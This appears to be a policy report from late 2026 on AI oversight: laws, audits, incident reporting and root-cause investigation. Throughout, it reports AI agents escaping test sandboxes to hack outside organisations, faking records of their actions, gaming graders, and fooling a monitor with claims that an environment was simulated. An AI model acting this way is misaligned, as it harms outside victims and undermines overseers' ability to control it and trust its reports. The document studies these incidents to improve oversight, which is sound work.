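A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Like the rechecks in the Gujarat experiment, this rule makes it risky for an auditor to stay silent. It may be less effective than random rechecks, since a flaw might stay hidden for years before the government has grounds to act.

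The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and enforce the reporting rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

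*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, still hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the text and might go ahead without him. The original would have displaced state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, while her version would displace only weaker ones and add audits of how companies use AI to build new models. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

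| Law or bill | Powers and penalties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand information and access from developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, and can order a model's withdrawal. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million | Powers in force since 2 August; several requests sent; formal proceedings expected |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories promise outside evaluations and incident reports. No separate fine | OpenAI and Anthropic have signed |
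| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents; large ones must also follow a published framework. Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Proposed approved private certifiers and a register of auditors. No power for the state to inspect developers | Introduced in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers must report incidents to the state. Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
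| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, defined as in California | One of three state laws that the original FRONTIER Act would displace |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, annual audits and licensed verifiers. Up to $1 million per violation per day | A bill; co-author revising it |

The size of the penalty affects whether hiding an incident pays. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a reportable incident it hides will be discovered. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, its expected fine is at most $300,000. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, the expected fine for 100 days of silence could reach $30 million (0.3 × 100 × $1 million). In the EU, a company with €20 billion in annual sales would face an expected fine of up to €180 million (0.3 × 0.03 × €20 billion). If reporting would lose the company $20 million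 in business, California's fine alone gives it little reason to report. Being caught would also damage its reputation, but authorities often impose much less than the maximum fine.

### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Most accounts agree that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues write that the breach did not trigger the law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that says the same. Arnold and Llerena examined the law's relevant definition in detail and were less certain.

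A critical safety incident can take four forms. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that California's AI law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI did not design the test to make the models deceive it or attack a real company.

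Evidence of deception has also become stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR and Redwood reported that some of the agents had faked records of their actions. The last condition is still the hardest to meet. A state lawyer could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company on their own showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the damage was far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

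OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether its own incident met all these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that a state often needs the report to find out whether there was deception or increased risk, so it makes little sense to require proof of either before a report is due.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but OpenAI, which opposed it, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

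New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same doubts apply. New York's law was not yet in force.

The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers disagree. The Commission could also argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of its internal research, since Article 55 covers risks that arise during a model's development.

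Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, so the exemption could matter a great deal. OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had been in force for a year.

Even so, the Commission has already asked about things outside the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation, such as how many incidents there had been and which models were responsible. It also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. METR and Redwood published their findings, but the Commission has not published the replies.

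The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the incident. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one was harmed, and the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it had only configured a test badly. OpenAI is large enough to need a licensed verifier, which might have noticed the weak isolation before July, though an audit can't check every test environment.

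OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced it and well within California's 15-day limit, so a legal duty to report would not necessarily have made OpenAI disclose sooner. Such a duty would matter more when no outside victim notices anything. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes. Others may have had escapes that they didn't disclose.

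An inspection after the breach would also have been difficult because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. Inspection laws would be more useful if they also required companies to preserve the model and its logs after a serious incident.

### Voluntary commitments and government testing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that commits them to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, NPR reports. The companies also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they can choose who that is and what it sees. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

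Public promises are useful because journalists and investors can ask whether a company has kept them, but they do little to help an evaluator negotiate terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

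The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Semafor reports that officials explained the framework to a few invited companies but told them the government would not publish it. Companies that weren't invited may stay out because they don't know what a review involves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well feel unable to refuse a review. Outsiders can't check whether the reviews are fair or thorough without reading the rules.

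The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best access of any outside evaluator, but it has no legal power to demand a model. Its access also depends on the US government as well as on the companies. TVN24 reports that the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving models to the institute, and that it lifted the block in October 2026, which let the institute test new systems early again. A British law compelling access might not have solved the problem, since an American company can't easily obey a foreign regulator if its own government forbids it to.

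### General powers: the FTC, Congress and the courts

Governments can also investigate AI companies under laws that aren't specific to AI. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce those demands, so the companies can't limit the inquiry to questions they have agreed to.

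The FTC has to tie what it finds to its legal mandate against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't use, the FTC has a clear basis for a case. A company that never promised the safeguard is harder to pursue, though the agency could try to show that leaving it out was unfair. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement.

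Congress can issue subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testify. When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October about its dismissed researchers, they could only request answers. They will control the committees from January, and Lau and colleagues expect their investigations to cover whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee can publish its findings, but it can't fine a company over an unsafe model or order it to make changes.

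Lawsuits can also compel disclosure, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. California could therefore obtain OpenAI's internal records through its case against the company. Getting them may take years, and a settlement could leave most of them secret.

### Objections and replies

**Cost** is the objection companies raise most often, but auditors' fees are unlikely to be the main problem. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so a basic audit at Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000 would add about 0.2%. Delay could cost much more. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could hold up new competitors while established companies carry on.

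The bill's thresholds partly address this, since a small start-up wouldn't need a licensed verifier. The bill would also have a government watchdog examine the market for assessors every year. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and a full report later, and cover less urgent matters in periodic reports. This would also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

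Companies worry that a leaked report about an escaped model could reveal trade secrets or show others how to repeat the attack. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires officials to consider those risks when they pass a report to another part of government. From January 2027, the state must also publish an anonymised summary every year. Regulators could also read the most sensitive details at the company instead of keeping copies.

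Too much secrecy defeats the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that stop agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because a state office may lack both the expertise and the authority to respond. The AI Act at least allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements.

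**Rules can go out of date** soon after legislators write them. Fathom proposes licensing verifiers and letting them improve their methods, so that the law doesn't have to prescribe a particular test. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the reporting rules as it learns which incidents matter.

Current laws and bills could give regulators more power to update which developers they cover. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers and replaced it with annual recommendations to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If training became ten times more efficient, a company could build a dangerous model below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

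Industry influence can weaken a law before it passes, as it did with SB 53, and its enforcement afterwards. OpenAI now supports compulsory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support may be sincere, but a modest federal law could also suit a company that wants to avoid stricter state laws. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, thinks audits by private firms are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

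Government reviewers would avoid the conflict of interest of being paid by the companies they review, but their agency would depend on a small number of experts, many of whom might have worked for AI companies or want to. Giving several authorities the right to act seems safer. The FRONTIER Act does this by letting state attorneys general enforce its reporting rules, so a company would have to win over more than one office.

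Foreign governments can also pressure a regulator. Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use the strong powers the law gives it.

If a company must report an incident to the government but the government tells nobody else, the public still depends on an institution it can't check. The unpublished American framework shows that this is a real danger. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including staff at OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the July breach, which they could do only because OpenAI had made some of the facts public.

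In October, scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a new body that would set security standards for the industry and keep a register of serious incidents, which they want to become public eventually. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, declined to sign because he considers the recent incidents mainly engineering errors. A register would be useful even if he is right, since other companies could learn from those errors. It could name the company and the type of failure after a delay, and leave out details that would help an attacker. California's summary will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to see which company keeps having the same kind of accident.

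## How a finding becomes a fix

A fault can remain even after the law has made a company report the accident it caused, or after an outsider has proved and published it. Somebody at the company still has to take responsibility for the finding, work out the cause and change the system. Someone else should then check that the change worked, and the company should look for the same fault in its other systems.

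### From report to repair

Suppose a pharmacist tests a health chatbot and finds that it recommends a dangerous dose in 20% of its answers to questions about children's medicines. She publishes the figure and emails the vendor 40 questions that produced dangerous answers.

An outside researcher's email reporting a finding may land in a shared inbox that nobody in particular has to answer. If an engineer picks it up, he may have no authority to delay next week's release. The finding needs an owner who has a deadline and the authority to make changes.

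The engineer may also skip the search for a cause. Perhaps the model confuses the daily dose with the dose in a single tablet. He could retrain it, but it's quicker to add a filter that blocks the pharmacist's 40 questions. When he runs them again, he gets no dangerous answers, so he closes the report. If he tried 300 new questions, the chatbot would still give a dangerous answer to about 60 of them, because the filter didn't fix the cause.

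The pharmacist could guard against this by sending the vendor 20 of the questions and keeping the other 20 for a retest. The vendor would have fewer examples, but it can write more of its own. Even a proper repair may fix only one product. A hospital's triage tool that runs on an older copy of the model could have the same fault, and the hospital may never hear about her email.

Industries with much stronger oversight also patch symptoms without fixing the cause. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the US regulator had airlines add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots could counter the plane's automatic controls. The faulty software stayed in service while Boeing worked on a new version, and a second plane crashed less than five months after the first.

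### Twelve weeks from breach to notice

In June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, the model got into a private statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives most of the dates.

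| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model opens non-public Medicare statistics | 0 |
| August | OpenAI finds out | 44–74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 84 |
| Late September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | About 100 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 110 |

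OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its model had done, and it noticed only because the Hugging Face breach had led it to review other incidents. It then waited between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That was a poor reason to delay a warning, though it is a good reason to delay a diagnosis. Services Australia, which operates Medicare, did not need to know why the model had broken in before securing the portal and saving its own logs. Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

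The email went to a publicly listed address. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The government therefore added its own delay, which OpenAI could have shortened by also contacting a minister.

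OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and tests, and an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. Kwon said this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but the alarm evidently did not prevent the hack.

OpenAI is looking for similar cases by reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, so if the review misses a case, the victim may not find it either.

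### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Some of the best evidence that publishing a fault gets it repaired concerns a simpler technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women.

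Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
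| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Microsoft cut its error rate by 93%, Megvii by 88% and IBM by 51%. Amazon's error rate in August 2018 was close to IBM's and Megvii's original rates, which suggests that the improvements didn't simply reflect progress across the industry. It also suggests that reading about a fault in rivals' products had not led Amazon to fix the same fault in its own. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version.

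The study has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show how much they improved over the same period. The retest also used the original photographs, so the named companies may have improved more on faces like those than on others. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% from its own test on similar photographs. Different settings may explain part of the gap between that figure and the retest's 17%, but the gap is still a good reason to have an outsider check a repair.

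Facial analysis was an unusually favourable case. The fault was clearly quantified and easy to understand, and the companies could reduce it with more varied training data. Evidence from 2026 is thinner. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR then published an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if differences in the final text affected its opinion. This is good follow-up, but it is a single case, and the correction was to a report rather than a model.

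### Finding the cause

A company can misdiagnose a fault even when it investigates in good faith. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation.

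Less than two months later, Anthropic revised this diagnosis. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 model from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making the surroundings look more real barely changed what the model did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore couldn't fully explain the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing a task.

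Under the first diagnosis, the fix was better-sealed test environments. These would have prevented the break-ins but left Anthropic with a model willing to cause harm whenever a seal failed.

A company can also make the opposite mistake of diagnosing misalignment where there is none. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Retraining a model that had only misread an ambiguous instruction could waste months.

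Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes into three kinds. Applied to the Claude incidents, each kind suggests a different repair:

- **System factors** come from how a developer built the agent. Training tasks that rewarded cheating may have played a part, and Anthropic would have to remove them.
- **Contextual factors** come from the agent's surroundings, such as the open connection and a prompt that wrongly stated there was no internet access. The testing partner could correct both.
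- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand or decide correctly. Claude's biased reading of the evidence is an example, and repairing it probably takes further training.

To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, details of its tools, documents about the system, and access to the system. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

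Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it did find that newer models behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company thinks changes in training explain the improvement. But 30% is still high, the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, and no outsider has confirmed the figures.

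### METR's proposal and Anthropic's agreement

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly and whether the company's planned changes would deal with the cause.

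According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or use the original environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

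For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see how its behaviour changes. If agents trained without a set of hackable tasks stop attacking outsiders, those tasks were probably a cause. Such tests provide strong evidence, but retraining a large model can be very expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

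METR and Redwood's August investigation at OpenAI was narrow, since its terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, goes further. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

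Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR before the inquiry had properly begun. It was in a set of transcripts that their first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The company found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

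That result is reassuring but not conclusive. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's monitors missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A search in which Claude reads Claude's transcripts could make similar mistakes, so it would be useful for METR to recheck a random sample by other means.

By 23 November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its updates. The list also omits its August report on OpenAI, so it may be incomplete. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that came from a separate project on how the company uses AI to speed up its research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

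### How aviation investigates accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. Unlike METR, it has a legal right to inspect wreckage and records and can subpoena evidence. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the board chooses the questions and writes the conclusions. A board that investigates AI could use company engineers in the same way.

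Aviation also separates finding causes from assigning blame. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and US law bars people from using the NTSB's official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An engineer who switched off a monitor may be more willing to admit it if people suing her employer can't use the report as evidence. Regulators and courts can still punish misconduct, but the case has to be investigated and proved separately.

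The best idea for AI evaluators to copy may be how the NTSB follows up on its recommendations. The board can't force anyone to adopt them, but it publishes each one and keeps it open until the board is satisfied with the response or gives up on getting a better one. The public record shows whether the board considered the response acceptable. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations made to the department. If AI evaluators kept a similar list, readers could quickly see which findings a company had ignored.

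Air accident investigators also look beyond the last person to make a mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a standard method that starts from an unsafe act and works back through the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the organisation. At OpenAI, investigators using this method would trace the agents' attack on Hugging Face to their impossible tasks, then to the weak monitoring and the executives who had reportedly dismissed warnings about it.

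The comparison has limits. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas Australia apparently didn't know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI disclosed it. There may also be too many AI incidents for a board to investigate them all. METR documented 44 in its Frontier Risk Report alone. For a board to work, companies would have to be required to report incidents, and the board would have to choose a few to examine closely.

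### A registry of incidents

About 400 scientists proposed a registry on 13 October 2026 that would cover every security incident involving a containment failure, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Their open letter also asks that the most advanced models start out disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports.

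*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", so they don't attribute everything to the power of the new models. Once a registry had described such a lapse, another company could check in an afternoon whether its own systems had an open connection.

Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ezell and colleagues explain that most of their information is public or voluntary, so they usually lack the logs and reasoning that would reveal a cause. An entry can also predate a deeper diagnosis. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary, dated 1 September, that attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic published its deeper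 diagnosis later that month.

A registry that records only the first account of each incident could spread the wrong lesson. Each entry should also state what the company changed, who checked the change and whether other developers have looked for the same fault. The entry should stay open until someone outside the company has confirmed the repair. Maintaining this registry would take more staff than keeping a list of press reports, but it would help other developers much more.

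### Who can order a halt

Inside a company, someone has to make sure findings don't get lost between teams. Internal audit is a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as standard in listed companies and finance. They found little evidence that outside checks of leading AI companies covered company-wide governance.

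Internal auditors can't bring about an outside correction, because they answer to the owner. But they can keep an outsider's finding from being dropped. They could record who is responsible for it, test the repair and tell the board when a deadline has passed. A manager who wants to ignore an awkward report would then have to explain why to the board.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes who may approve or override a release. They expect audits of models to be the most expensive and to go out of date fastest. Governance changes more slowly, so a check of who can stop a release stays useful for longer. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits.

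They see advantages in a team that combines a permanent in-house head of audit with outside specialists. The specialists add expertise and credibility, while the head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. Independence is still hard to protect when a company's founder dominates the board.

Internal auditors only advise, so someone else has to order a halt. At OpenAI, the safety and security committee of the nonprofit foundation's board can stop a release, under commitments the company made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. But the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both involved unreleased models. A review just before release would have come too late, so someone also needs the power to stop training and internal tests. That person must be reachable at night and free to act without first proving the cause. Outside the companies, the European Commission can order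 a model off the EU market, but embedded evaluators have no such power.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest argument that AI companies can correct themselves is that they stopped some of their work in 2026, at considerable cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases.

In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please a grader. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks its models train on) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating, and required each repaired one to pass a new review.

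After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks while it built software to block escape attempts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

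Anthropic used its pauses to look for causes and repair them, so they are better evidence of correction than a delay alone would be. But the repairs were incomplete. Anthropic admits that staff sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training. The April overhaul also largely missed evaluations, where the July incidents originated.

Anthropic seems to have made the February and April changes on its own initiative. Outsiders had more to do with the summer's pauses. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, and this prompted Anthropic to search for escapes by its own models. One company's disclosure led a rival to find the same kind of fault. The Gender Shades audit doesn't seem to have had that effect at Amazon.

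Outsiders could verify little of this. They can see that a model hasn't been released, but not whether safety was the real reason. They can't see a pause in training, and Anthropic published its detailed account of the April freeze only on 31 August. Its figure of 10% comes from its own review. To check such claims, an evaluator would need records of computing use, the list of environments before and after the freeze, and a sample of the repaired environments to attack.

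OpenAI has allowed one check of this kind. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat its internal system for monitoring agents, and in October METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Once OpenAI has patched them, a second attempt with different methods could show whether the patches made the system safer or only blocked known attacks.
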